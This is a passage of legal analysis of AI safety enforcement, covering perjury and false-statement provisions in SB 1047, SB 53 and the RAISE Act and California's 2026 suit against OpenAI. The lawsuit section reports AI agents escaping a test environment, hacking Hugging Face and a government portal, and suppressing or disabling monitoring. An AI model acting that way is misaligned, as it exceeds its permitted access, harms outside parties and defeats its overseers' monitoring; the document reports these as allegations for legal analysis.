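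A small fine might even increase violations. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents for collecting their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for, and the number stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. A $1 million fine could have the same effect on a company that had previously treated its safety promises as binding. The comparison is loose, because a judgment under section 22757.15 would include a finding that the company broke the law, while a day-care fine involves no such finding.

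## Certifying safety under penalty of perjury

The fines in the three bills apply to companies. Until August 2024, SB 1047 also had a perjury clause, under which the officer who signed the certification of compliance could be jailed for a deliberate lie. Failing to foresee misuse is not perjury under California law, although opponents told start-up founders that the clause would jail developers for it. The clause did create some risk for an officer who signed without checking.

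### What the officer had to certify

The perjury clause in California's bill was extended to more filings during the spring of 2024. In the California Legislature text of 8 April, it applied only to developers that judged a model safe before training it, who had to certify the basis for that judgment to the proposed Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury. Developers of other covered models had to file an annual certification of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, but the requirement for that filing did not yet mention perjury.

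The 16 April text of California's SB 1047 added the penalty-of-perjury clause to the annual certification and to the certificate that a developer filed if it tested a finished model and concluded that the model was exempt from most duties. In June the Assembly removed the exemption and the two certificates that supported it. The certification of compliance remained, and according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the developer had to renew it every year for as long as the model was in, or available for, commercial or public use.

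That certificate mixed three kinds of statement:

- facts about the past, such as the outcome of the developer's tests
- a claim to have complied with the bill's duties, some of which used vague terms such as "reasonable assurance"
- estimates of the harm that the model might cause, and of the risk that following the safety document would not prevent it

The Frontier Model Division would have reviewed the certificates each year and published a summary of its findings. The division would also have advised the attorney general (AG), so a false certificate could have distorted that advice.

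### Perjury under California's Penal Code

Section 118 of the Penal Code defines perjury. To convict an officer over a certificate, a prosecutor would have had to prove that:

- the officer certified it under penalty of perjury, in a case where state law provides for that
- it contained a false statement
- the statement was material, meaning that it could have influenced the officials who received it
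- the officer wilfully stated it as true, knowing that it was false

Section 118 also bars a conviction if the only proof of falsity is one witness who contradicts the defendant. Section 126 sets the sentence at two, three or four years, which people without a serious criminal record usually serve in a county jail. Perjury does not require that anyone be harmed.

Suppose an engineer spends a month testing whether a new model can help people make a biological weapon. She finds nothing worrying and rates the risk as low. The chief technology officer reads her results and certifies them. Six months later an attacker gets around the model's safeguards by a method nobody had thought to test, and uses the model to make a weapon that kills 200 people.

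The forecast was badly wrong, but nobody committed perjury. The engineer signed nothing, and the officer described the tests truthfully and believed the rating when he signed. Under California's standard jury instruction on perjury, CALCRIM No. 2640, a defendant who actually believed a statement is not guilty, even if the belief was mistaken. Whether the company owes damages or a civil penalty for the deaths would depend on its precautions, not on the certificate.

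Now suppose the launch date is close and the engineer never runs the tests. The officer knows this and certifies that the tests found no dangerous capability. His statement is knowingly false, and it is material because the Division would use test results to decide which developers to look at more closely. Computer logs showing that the tests never ran, together with the engineer's testimony, would satisfy the rule about witnesses. He is guilty even if the model is harmless and nobody misuses it.

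A harder case between these two is an officer who certifies, without asking anyone, that the company ran every test it had promised, when one team had skipped half of them. He did not know the statement was false, but section 125 of the Penal Code treats an unqualified statement that the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to one he knows to be false. A prosecutor could rely on that section, and the officer could reply that he honestly believed his staff had done their work. The verdict would probably depend on whether he had formed any belief or had simply signed. He could have avoided the problem by certifying that he was relying on a named colleague's report.

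### The claim that developers would go to jail

In June 2024 the start-up accelerator Y Combinator organised a letter against California's bill, which roughly 140 AI start-ups reportedly signed. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* quotes the letter's central claim, that because of the perjury clause developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The letter said no other product faced this standard of liability.

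The claim was false. The engineer and the officer in the first example failed to anticipate misuse, but neither committed a crime. Unlike product liability, perjury depends on what a person swore rather than on what a product did. The bill's "developer" was also usually a company, and a senior officer signed for it, so most of the software developers who read the letter would never have signed a certificate.

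Andreessen Horowitz made a similar argument, and some of it was closer to the bill's text. In its introduction to *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an interview with one of its partners published on 19 June, the firm warned that a developer could be jailed for perjury for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new agency. The firm left out that this was true only if the misrepresentation was deliberate.

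Midha went further in the interview, objecting to "criminal liability on model developers when downstream users do something bad", although the perjury clause did not depend on what users did. He also claimed that developers would have to prove that nobody could use their models for the listed harms. The bill's standard was "reasonable assurance", and the July text stated that this did not mean certainty. Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged this in its letter of 2 August.

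The interview's introduction also said that developers would certify a model as free of hazardous capabilities before training it. This matched the spring versions of the bill, although from 16 April a developer could avoid making that prediction by not claiming the exemption. On 18 June, the day before the interview appeared, the Assembly's privacy committee took up the amendments that abolished the exemption.

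*SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the technology trade association Chamber of Progress, gave the hypothetical example of a criminal using an AI model to write a phishing email and the model's developer then being investigated for perjury. It compared this to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang. The association was right that perjury carries up to four years' imprisonment. But a criminal's later use of a model does not make an earlier certificate false, and the harm from one fraudulent email falls far short of the mass casualties or $500 million in damage the certificate concerned.

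On 1 July, Wiener (2024) replied to both firms in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, calling the jail claim "categorically false" and a scare tactic. He correctly explained that perjury requires an intentional lie, whether on a tax return or a driving licence application, that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," and that neither harms resulting from a model nor incorrect predictions about its performance are perjury.

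Wiener's letter also had errors. He wrote that the firms were spreading fear about criminal exposure "that simply does not exist in the bill". But the official digest of the 16 April version, written by the legislature's lawyers, described the bill as "expanding the scope of the crime of perjury". His next paragraph more accurately limited the criminal liability to people who intentionally lie to the government.

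He also assured start-ups that the bill did not cover them. That was true of nearly all start-ups, but Andreessen Horowitz answered that several companies it had funded had received well over $100 million for training. The July text also had no minimum cost for fine-tuning, so a start-up that used 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model would have become a developer after spending perhaps $22 million to $30 million, at the computing prices used earlier.

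Wiener's letter differed most from the bill's text on civil enforcement. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer skipped its safety duties and a catastrophe then followed, but the 3 July text allowed a penalty for any violation. Opponents of the bill wrote that summer that honest mistakes led to jail.

### What worried careful critics

The Andreessen Horowitz letter of 2 August, signed by the firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, made a better case than the June claims that honest engineers would go to jail. It argued instead that officers would have to swear to things nobody could state precisely, such as the size of the harms a model "may reasonably cause". An officer would have to decide which risks to mention and how to describe them, and might face a criminal charge for leaving out a terrible but unlikely one.

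Ramaswamy also corrected Wiener, pointing out that perjury in California requires wilfulness, which is not quite the same as intent. Wilfulness means a willingness to do the act and knowledge of the relevant facts. The correction helps Ramaswamy's argument less than it appears to, because section 118 separately requires that the person know the statement is false. An officer who believes his risk estimate therefore does not commit perjury, however a court defines wilfulness. Leaving out a risk is also not a false statement unless the certificate claims to be complete.

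The vagueness of "reasonable assurance" is a more serious objection. An officer who certified compliance was swearing that the safety document met a standard which, according to the letter, the bill defined only as something short of certainty. The letter added that vague laws may be unconstitutional, particularly if they carry criminal penalties. At a trial the vagueness would help the officer, because it would be hard to prove he knew he had failed to meet so unclear a standard, but it would not protect him from being investigated.

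Prosecutors' discretion makes that investigation a bigger threat. Only the AG could bring a civil suit under SB 1047, but California's 58 elected district attorneys handle most criminal cases and could have brought perjury charges. After an attack that killed hundreds of people, a district attorney would be under great pressure to charge someone. If an engineer had written "I'm not comfortable with this," the message would look like proof that the officer knew of the danger. The officer would probably be acquitted, but only after two years of legal bills, and his career would be ruined. This is the most persuasive reason to think the clause would have worried honest people, and it does not depend on misreading the law.

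*California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, an opinion piece from the education company DeepLearning.AI, predicted that this worry would lead some developers to hire expensive lawyers and others not to release advanced models at all. It suggested that developers rely on expert advice as evidence that they did not intend to lie. This is sound advice that would also make the certificates more accurate.

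Nobody identified a developer that had changed its plans because of the perjury clause, and a company able to spend $100 million on computing can afford legal advice. The campaign against the bill also caused some of the fear. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* describes an Andreessen Horowitz website that gave Californians a form letter to send to their representatives. The Y Combinator letter reached founders who had little reason to look up section 118.

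The better argument about incentives is that the certificates would be less informative. Ramaswamy predicted that lawyers would tell officers to list every conceivable risk, and he compared this to the overload of disclosures in company reports. Even an officer who understands section 125 has a reason to do this, because the section penalises unqualified statements. The Division might have received a long list of possible disasters from every developer without learning which one had a dangerous model.

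### The comparison with company accounts

Executives of public companies can already go to prison for knowingly signing false certificates about their financial reports. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that they have reviewed each quarterly and annual report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact. Section 906 requires a second certificate and makes it a crime to sign one knowing that the report does not comply with the section's requirements. The maximum sentence is 10 years, or 20 if the officer acted wilfully.

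These penalties are much heavier than the four years for perjury, yet executives still sign. Many companies first have managers sign for their own departments, so that the chief executive can rely on their statements. SB 1047's certificate could have had the same effect. A chief technology officer facing jail for a lie would want the head of testing to confirm in writing that the tests took place, and an officer with that confirmation would face little risk under section 125.

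Convictions are also hard to get, which can give some comfort to honest and dishonest officers alike. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive tried under Sarbanes-Oxley. A jury acquitted him in 2005, even though several of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud and testified against him.

The comparison fails in several ways. A company's accounts mostly describe the past and follow detailed rules, and an independent auditor checks them. They contain some estimates, such as how many customers will not pay their debts, but accountants have decades of data on that. In 2024 no one had comparable data on AI catastrophes or an accepted method for measuring the risk.

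Federal law also protects executives who make forecasts. Officers sign the section 302 certificate only "based on the officer's knowledge," and a separate statute shields companies from many private suits over forward-looking statements that carry proper warnings. SB 1047's April text put no such limit on the annual certificate, which required an assessment of future risk. Its protection for good-faith errors applied only to the exemption.

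It is also unclear whether such certificates achieve much. In June 2002, shortly before Sarbanes-Oxley, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of several hundred large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that investors reacted no differently to companies whose executives certified on time than to those whose executives did not. This suggests that the signatures gave investors no new information, but it is weak evidence on whether swearing deters lies, because investors may have already known which companies to distrust.

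Sarbanes-Oxley therefore supports a narrower clause than the one in SB 1047. The bill could have required officers to swear to facts, such as which tests the company ran, when, and with what results, and let them give forecasts without an oath. Officers would then have risked perjury charges for inventing test results but not for making a forecast that proved wrong. They would also have had less reason to pad the certificate with unlikely disasters. The August amendments instead removed the perjury clause.

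### What replaced the clause

Wiener announced the removal on 15 August, repeating that opponents "had misrepresented this provision". He said the change replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, which would still deter people from lying to the government. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors, wrote instead that the bill now created no new criminal liability and that the renamed "statements of compliance" would fall under existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency. He did not mention a civil penalty for false statements by developers.

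The final California Legislature text supports Calvin. An officer of the same rank still had to sign the statement, but it now went to the Attorney General. It had to describe how the officer had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed, and give contact details for any outsiders the officer had relied on. The text does not mention perjury, an oath or any special penalty for a false statement.

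A developer that filed a false statement would have breached its duty to file a proper one. But the August harm condition applied to this breach too, and a false statement rarely causes harm or an imminent risk by itself. If the developer had invented its test results and the model proved harmless, the AG could have sought an injunction ordering it to correct the statement, but not a fine.

Section 22607 would have barred developers from making false or materially misleading statements about their safety documents, but only "in a manner that violates" other provisions of state law, so it prohibited only what was already illegal and did not supply the missing penalty. It is among the whistleblower protections, where the AG could seek a fine only for conduct that also breached the Labor Code.

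Under the bill's final text, the AG could have fined an outside auditor who knowingly made a material misrepresentation in an audit report, whether or not it caused harm. (The penalty section cites the wrong paragraph, but it also covers any intentional breach of the audit rules, so the mistake would not have mattered.) A developer who told the AG the same lie about its tests would usually not have risked a fine. Wiener described the amendment as replacing criminal penalties with civil ones, which is accurate for auditors but not for developers.

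Calvin did not name the existing law on false documents. The most likely candidate is section 115 of the Penal Code, which makes it a felony, with a sentence of up to three years, to knowingly offer a false "instrument" for filing in a public office. Courts have read "instrument" fairly broadly. In *People v. Powers* (2004), a California appeal court applied the section to false records of a fishing boat's catch. A statement of compliance filed with the AG might well have counted too.

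If so, the officer who reported tests that never took place could still have gone to prison, for up to three years instead of four. Wiener was right that the bill itself no longer contained a criminal penalty. In practice, the change would have made less difference to a lying officer than either side suggested, though he could have disputed whether the document was an instrument. The change helped an honest officer more, because section 115 requires the filer to know that the document is false, and the rule about unqualified statements is part of perjury law.

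### Bans on false statements in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53 dropped the officer's statement and instead bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

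The ban is wider than perjury in three ways. It covers blog posts and interviews as well as official filings. It also covers statements that are true but misleading, whereas a literally true answer is not perjury under *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a decision on federal perjury law that California's courts have followed. Finally, its exception requires a statement to be reasonable as well as sincere, so a company can break the law by making an absurd claim that it sincerely believes, while an officer who swore to the same claim with the same belief would not commit perjury.

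It is weaker in its consequences, because the AG can fine only large developers and no officer pays anything.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents the act required. The March 2026 amendment replaced this prohibition with California's, including its good-faith exception. The amendment weakened the act in most respects, but it made this provision easier to enforce. The AG no longer has to prove that the company knew a statement was false, and can sue over statements outside the required documents.

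The table applies each law to the three examples.

| What happens | SB 1047 before August 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer reports an honest forecast that proves wrong | No crime | No false statement | No violation if the forecast was reasonable |
| An officer reports tests that nobody ran | Perjury, two to four years for the officer | No fine without harm or imminent risk; possible felony under section 115 | Civil penalty for a large developer |
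| An officer vouches for tests without checking, and staff had skipped them | Possible perjury under section 125 | No fine without harm or imminent risk | Civil penalty for a large developer if its belief was unreasonable |

Neither enacted law requires an oath or a declaration under penalty of perjury for any filing, including incident reports, summaries of internal risk and New York's ownership disclosure.

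A deliberate lie in a filing may still be a crime under general law. Section 115 of California's Penal Code could apply to a false incident report. New York's Penal Law makes it a misdemeanour to knowingly file a written instrument containing false information with a public office (section 175.30), and a felony if the filer intended to defraud the state (section 175.35). These laws apply only to documents filed with the government, so if a false claim appears only on a company's website, the AG can seek only the civil penalty.

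New York could restore the requirement for an officer's signature without a new statute, because the office that runs the RAISE Act can write regulations. Its parent department's cybersecurity rules already require banks and insurers to have their highest-ranking executive and chief information security officer sign an annual filing. The filing either certifies that the firm materially complied during the year or acknowledges that it did not and describes what went wrong. It is unsworn, and an officer who knows of a failure can truthfully sign the acknowledgment, whereas SB 1047 offered only a certificate of compliance.

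## Suing under general unfair competition and nuisance law

California's attorney general (AG) can sue an AI developer without an AI statute. The Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which begins at section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices in any industry. The Civil Code lets officials sue to end a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares. AG Rob Bonta relied on both laws when he sued OpenAI in November 2026. His case bears on the argument that the pre-harm clauses in SB 1047 and its successors were unnecessary because the AG could already sue before a disaster.

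### What the state must prove under the Unfair Competition Law

A practice breaks the UCL if it meets any one of three descriptions:

- Unlawful, meaning that it breaks some other law. The AG "borrows" the other law and can then use the UCL's remedies, even if the borrowed law has weaker ones.
- Fraudulent, meaning that it is likely to deceive the public. In *Committee on Children's Television v. General Foods* (1983), a case about advertising sugary cereals to children, the California Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need not show that anyone was actually deceived or lost money.
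- Unfair, the least settled of the three. Many courts weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness, but in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) the Supreme Court rejected that approach for suits between competitors and left open which test applies elsewhere.

None of these requires completed harm when the AG sues. Section 17203 lets a court issue an injunction against anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, and the penalty clause does not require harm. The AG also does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Since a 2004 ballot measure, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property, and they cannot collect penalties.

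The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation. A court can also order the company to stop the practice and to pay restitution, returning money or property it took from people through the practice. Since 2024 the AG has also been able to seek disgorgement, the surrender of profits.

### What the state must prove under nuisance law

A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), a case about a street gang in San Jose, the California Supreme Court required a public nuisance to be a substantial and unreasonable interference. An interference is unreasonable if its harm outweighs the social value of the defendant's conduct.

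In a nuisance case, the harm can lie partly in the future. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court upheld an order requiring companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside houses, knowing it was dangerous, to pay into a fund to inspect houses and remove the hazard. The state did not have to show that a child had been poisoned in each house. However, the paint was already on the walls. A court can also stop a nuisance that has not yet begun, but it will want evidence that harm is likely, and public fear of a technology is not enough.

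Nuisance law has no per-violation penalty, and the state cannot collect damages when it sues on the public's behalf to end a nuisance. The state instead asks for abatement, an order to remove the danger or pay for its removal. Abatement can be expensive; the paint companies settled for $305 million.

### The investigation and suit against OpenAI

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped from an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI has acknowledged it. The state and the company dispute whether OpenAI took proper care and told the truth about its precautions.

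Bonta's office announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He told a conference that month that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

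In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models during experiments while assuring the public that it runs those experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The state claims that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had got out, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

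These allegations fit what the state has to prove. The one about public assurances supports the "fraudulent" part of the UCL claim. On nuisance, IBTimes UK reports that the state argues the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, which is the comparison *Acuna* requires. The state also alleges that OpenAI "knew" its models were dangerous, and similar knowledge mattered in the lead paint case. OpenAI could answer that knowing a model can hack is different from knowing that it will escape.

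The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The gap supports the state's claim that OpenAI misled the public but does not prove it. IBTimes UK points out that these are self-reported incidents, not confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been too minor for anyone to expect an announcement. OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents on 16 September, so the state's claim depends partly on what the company had promised to disclose before then.

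The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. It says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI denies this. According to Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had briefed the AG's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. The state disputes the claim about severity, citing a June incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics.

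Pusateri also complained that the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That is not a defence in itself, since an AG may choose whom to sue, but it could matter at trial. If every lab tests its models in much the same way, OpenAI can argue that its methods were reasonable, and the state will have to show either that they were worse than its rivals' or that the whole industry's practice is unreasonable. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Pusateri listed steps OpenAI had taken since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. Those steps may help it resist an injunction, because a court has less reason to order what a company is already doing.

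The state wants orders to end the alleged unlawful practices and nuisance, along with penalties, restitution and disgorgement. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also wants "monetary damages", but the heading of the complaint lists only abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. Restitution would not cover Hugging Face's repair bill either, because OpenAI never received that money, so Hugging Face would have to bring its own suit to recover it.

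Press coverage up to 23 November mentions no answer from OpenAI in court, no hearing and no ruling. That is unsurprising, since defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint.

### Why SB 53 was not the main vehicle

SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when the agents attacked Hugging Face, but state officials said the attack did not meet the act's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The attack injured nobody, so OpenAI had no duty to report it as a loss of control.

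Wiener told Pho that Governor Newsom had made a mistake in choosing the narrower law over SB 1047. He has a point about reporting. SB 1047's final text would have required OpenAI to tell the AG within 72 hours if a model acted on its own without a user's request and this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. An attack by hundreds of agents on another company's servers would probably have qualified. It is less clear whether the AG could have won a penalty, because the breach itself would have had to cause the harm or pose an imminent risk.

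The state had better prospects with the other breaches that SB 53 lists. If OpenAI promised monitoring or isolated test environments in its published framework and did not provide them, the state could have sued it for failing to follow the framework. SB 53's ban on false statements might also have applied, but the "fraudulent" part of the UCL is broader because it covers misleading statements on any subject and has no good-faith exception.

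The complaint's heading cites the UCL and the Civil Code's section on abating nuisances, but not SB 53. The state may still rely on SB 53, because a complaint can allege that a practice is "unlawful" under another statute without naming that statute in the heading. However, press accounts of the UCL claim describe misleading statements and unauthorised access to other people's systems, not breaches of SB 53. The obvious statute to cite for the unauthorised access is section 502 of the Penal Code, California's computer crime statute. But section 502 punishes people who act knowingly, and OpenAI would say that it neither ordered the intrusion nor knew about it.

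Borrowing SB 53 in a UCL claim would let the state seek an injunction, which the act itself doesn't provide. If a company refused to publish a framework, the AG could call the refusal an unlawful practice and ask a court to order publication. SB 53 leaves remedies under existing law intact, which would counter an objection from OpenAI that the legislature meant the penalty to be the only remedy.

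The state could still add an SB 53 claim if documents from the lawsuit support one. It has a financial reason to do so, because the maximum penalty for one SB 53 violation is $1 million, the same as for 400 violations of the UCL. The state's position on reporting may also change. Officials judged the Hugging Face attack on its own, before the state had served its subpoena. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That is closer to deceiving monitors, which SB 53 can count as an incident even without any injury.

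### How many violations?

If the court treats each of 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum penalty at $2,500 each is $200,000 per defendant, or $400,000 for the two named companies. That is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size and less than half the cap for a single breach of SB 53.

The number of violations could be much higher, because the UCL does not define a violation and the unit to count depends on the state's theory. If the wrong is losing control of agents, it makes sense to count incidents. If the wrong is unauthorised access, the state might try to count each agent that took part. If the wrong is misleading the public, a court could count each person who received the misleading statement, as the California Supreme Court did in *Jayhill*, a case against encyclopaedia sellers.

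| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty per defendant |
|---|---|---|
| An incident that OpenAI disclosed publicly | 27 | $67,500 |
| An incident that OpenAI allegedly admitted to the state | 80 | $200,000 |
| An agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $1.75 million |
| A Californian who read a misleading safety claim (assuming 100,000 readers) | 100,000 | $250 million |

Large violation counts can survive appeal. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge counted about 275,000 violations, largely from brochures and other marketing materials, and imposed a $1,250 penalty for each. The appeal court struck out the penalties for spoken sales pitches, for lack of evidence about what the salespeople had said, but left about $302 million in place.

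The comparison with OpenAI is limited because Johnson & Johnson sent its materials to doctors and patients who were deciding about surgery, while OpenAI's statements about how it isolates experimental models probably mattered to far fewer of its customers. A judge must also consider the seriousness of the misconduct, how long it lasted, whether it was wilful and what the defendant is worth, and can set the penalty far below $2,500 per violation.

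In the earlier example, where an early release is worth $20 million and the developer has a 50% chance of being fined, a UCL penalty would deter the developer only if it expected a court to count more than 16,000 violations. A company that makes few public statements about safety can reasonably expect far fewer, but one that advertises its safety to millions of customers cannot be as sure.

### What a court could order

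The orders could matter more than the penalty. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. If such an order delayed a release by two weeks, at the $2.5 million of daily profit assumed in the earlier example, the delay would cost $35 million, or 175 times the $200,000 penalty. Section 17207 also sets a penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of a UCL injunction and counts each day of a continuing violation separately. A judge can also punish disobedience as contempt of court.

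An injunction would be difficult to write because it has to tell a company clearly what to do, so a judge would have to decide how isolated a test environment must be or how closely staff must watch the agents. Bonta has been wary of such details. When he and Delaware's attorney general warned OpenAI about ChatGPT's safety in September 2025, he said "We leave it to them for the how," according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). An order that only told OpenAI to test its models safely would be hard to enforce, but copying the safeguards OpenAI has already announced would be easier and would at least make them binding.

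Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a suit like this could lead to an order to improve monitoring and other safeguards, and to a fuller account of what happened. The state could get that account through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. If the state is right that OpenAI has been withholding information, discovery may matter more than the penalty. But Myrow notes that cases often reveal less if they settle before trial, and companies usually ask the court to keep sensitive documents confidential.

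### Whether existing law was enough

Bonta has said that existing law applies broadly to AI. "All antitrust laws apply, all consumer protection laws apply, all criminal laws apply," he told The San Francisco Standard. He was talking mainly about chatbots that harm children, and he was not arguing against new AI laws. At the conference in September 2026, he called for stronger oversight of powerful AI systems.

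General law reaches conduct before a catastrophe. California sued OpenAI although nobody had died, and it wants orders to prevent attacks on power grids and hospitals, though none has happened. The UCL does not require it to prove that such attacks are imminent, which gives the AG more freedom than SB 1047's final penalty clause would have. If SB 1047 had become law, the AG could arguably also have used the UCL to enforce the bill's duties, and sought $2,500 for a harmless breach that the August 2024 amendments had exempted from the bill's own penalty.

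Other states are also suing under general laws. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT users, and Florida had already filed a ten-count suit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Private groups can also sue under the UCL. On 12 November four advocacy groups published the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies as defendants. The groups must show that they lost money or property. The California Supreme Court made this easier in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where it accepted that an organisation can meet the test by diverting staff time to respond to a threat to its mission.

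The case against OpenAI is a weaker test of what the AG can do before any harm occurs, because Bonta sued after hundreds of agents had broken into another company and OpenAI had published a report about it. The table applies the two general laws to developers that have not yet harmed anyone.

| What the developer does | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| Skips tests that it publicly promised | Good claim that the promise misled the public | Weak without evidence that the model is dangerous |
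| Promises no tests and runs none | Possibly "unfair", under an unsettled test | Weak without evidence that the model is dangerous |
| Publishes no safety document | "Unlawful" if it breaches SB 53; otherwise little to sue over | None |
| Releases a model that its own tests found dangerous | Possibly "unfair"; fraudulent if it hides the results | Plausible if the tests show that serious harm is likely |

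A company that says nothing about safety is the hardest for the AG to sue. The AG can't claim deception if the company made no promise, or an unlawful act if no statute requires tests. That leaves the "unfair" claim, and the AG would have to persuade a judge, without any test results, that releasing an untested model does more harm than good. SB 53 partly solves this problem for large developers by requiring them to publish a framework, which the AG can then enforce as a promise under either law.

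The UCL and nuisance law also don't require companies to report incidents, so the state may not learn of a problem. California learned of the July attack because the victim noticed it and spoke up. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own systems, as the state alleges they did on another occasion, outsiders might never have heard about it. An AG with reason to suspect a breach can issue a subpoena, but the state complains that the one served on OpenAI produced very little. SB 1047 would have required companies to report incidents to the AG.

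Nuisance law is a less certain basis for a lawsuit than unfair competition law. Older nuisance cases concern physical dangers such as polluted water, and courts disagree about how far to extend the law. In 2021, a judge in Orange County, California, ruled against several counties that had sued opioid makers for creating a public nuisance, and Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson. The state will also have to show that OpenAI's testing affects a considerable number of people in California. The known attack on Hugging Face reached five customer datasets, according to the company's statement quoted by Xinhua, and some of the other alleged victims are foreign governments.

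These suits can take many years. Santa Clara County filed the lead paint case in 2000 and the companies settled in 2019. California sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016 and defended its penalty on appeal in 2022. An AG can ask for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until trial, within weeks of suing. The presumption in *IT Corp.* would help because the UCL expressly provides for injunctions. But the state would still have to show it will probably win, which is hardest where the law is unsettled and the company holds the evidence.

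Suing under a specific statute would not necessarily have been faster. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and no suit under it had produced a ruling by late November. The advantage of SB 53 is that a breach of its publishing or reporting duties is easier to prove than an unfair practice. OpenAI had opposed the bill but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that faces suits under broad laws in many states may prefer a stricter rule that it can read in advance.

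## What amendments, a veto and negotiation removed

These bills could lose enforcement provisions wherever someone had the power to stop the whole bill. The California Assembly's Appropriations Committee had that power over SB 1047 in August 2024, as did Governor Newsom in September. Governor Hochul had it over New York's RAISE Act in late 2025. Amendments on the California Assembly floor also lowered SB 53's top fine in September 2025.

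### The Appropriations Committee in August 2024

The Assembly Appropriations Committee decides whether bills that cost the state money reach the floor. Late in each session it rules on hundreds of bills at a single hearing, without testimony, and any it holds back do not advance. Anthropic had addressed its July letter, which requested changes to the bill, to the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks. On 15 August the committee passed SB 1047 with amendments that removed the perjury clause and limited fines on developers to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent risk.

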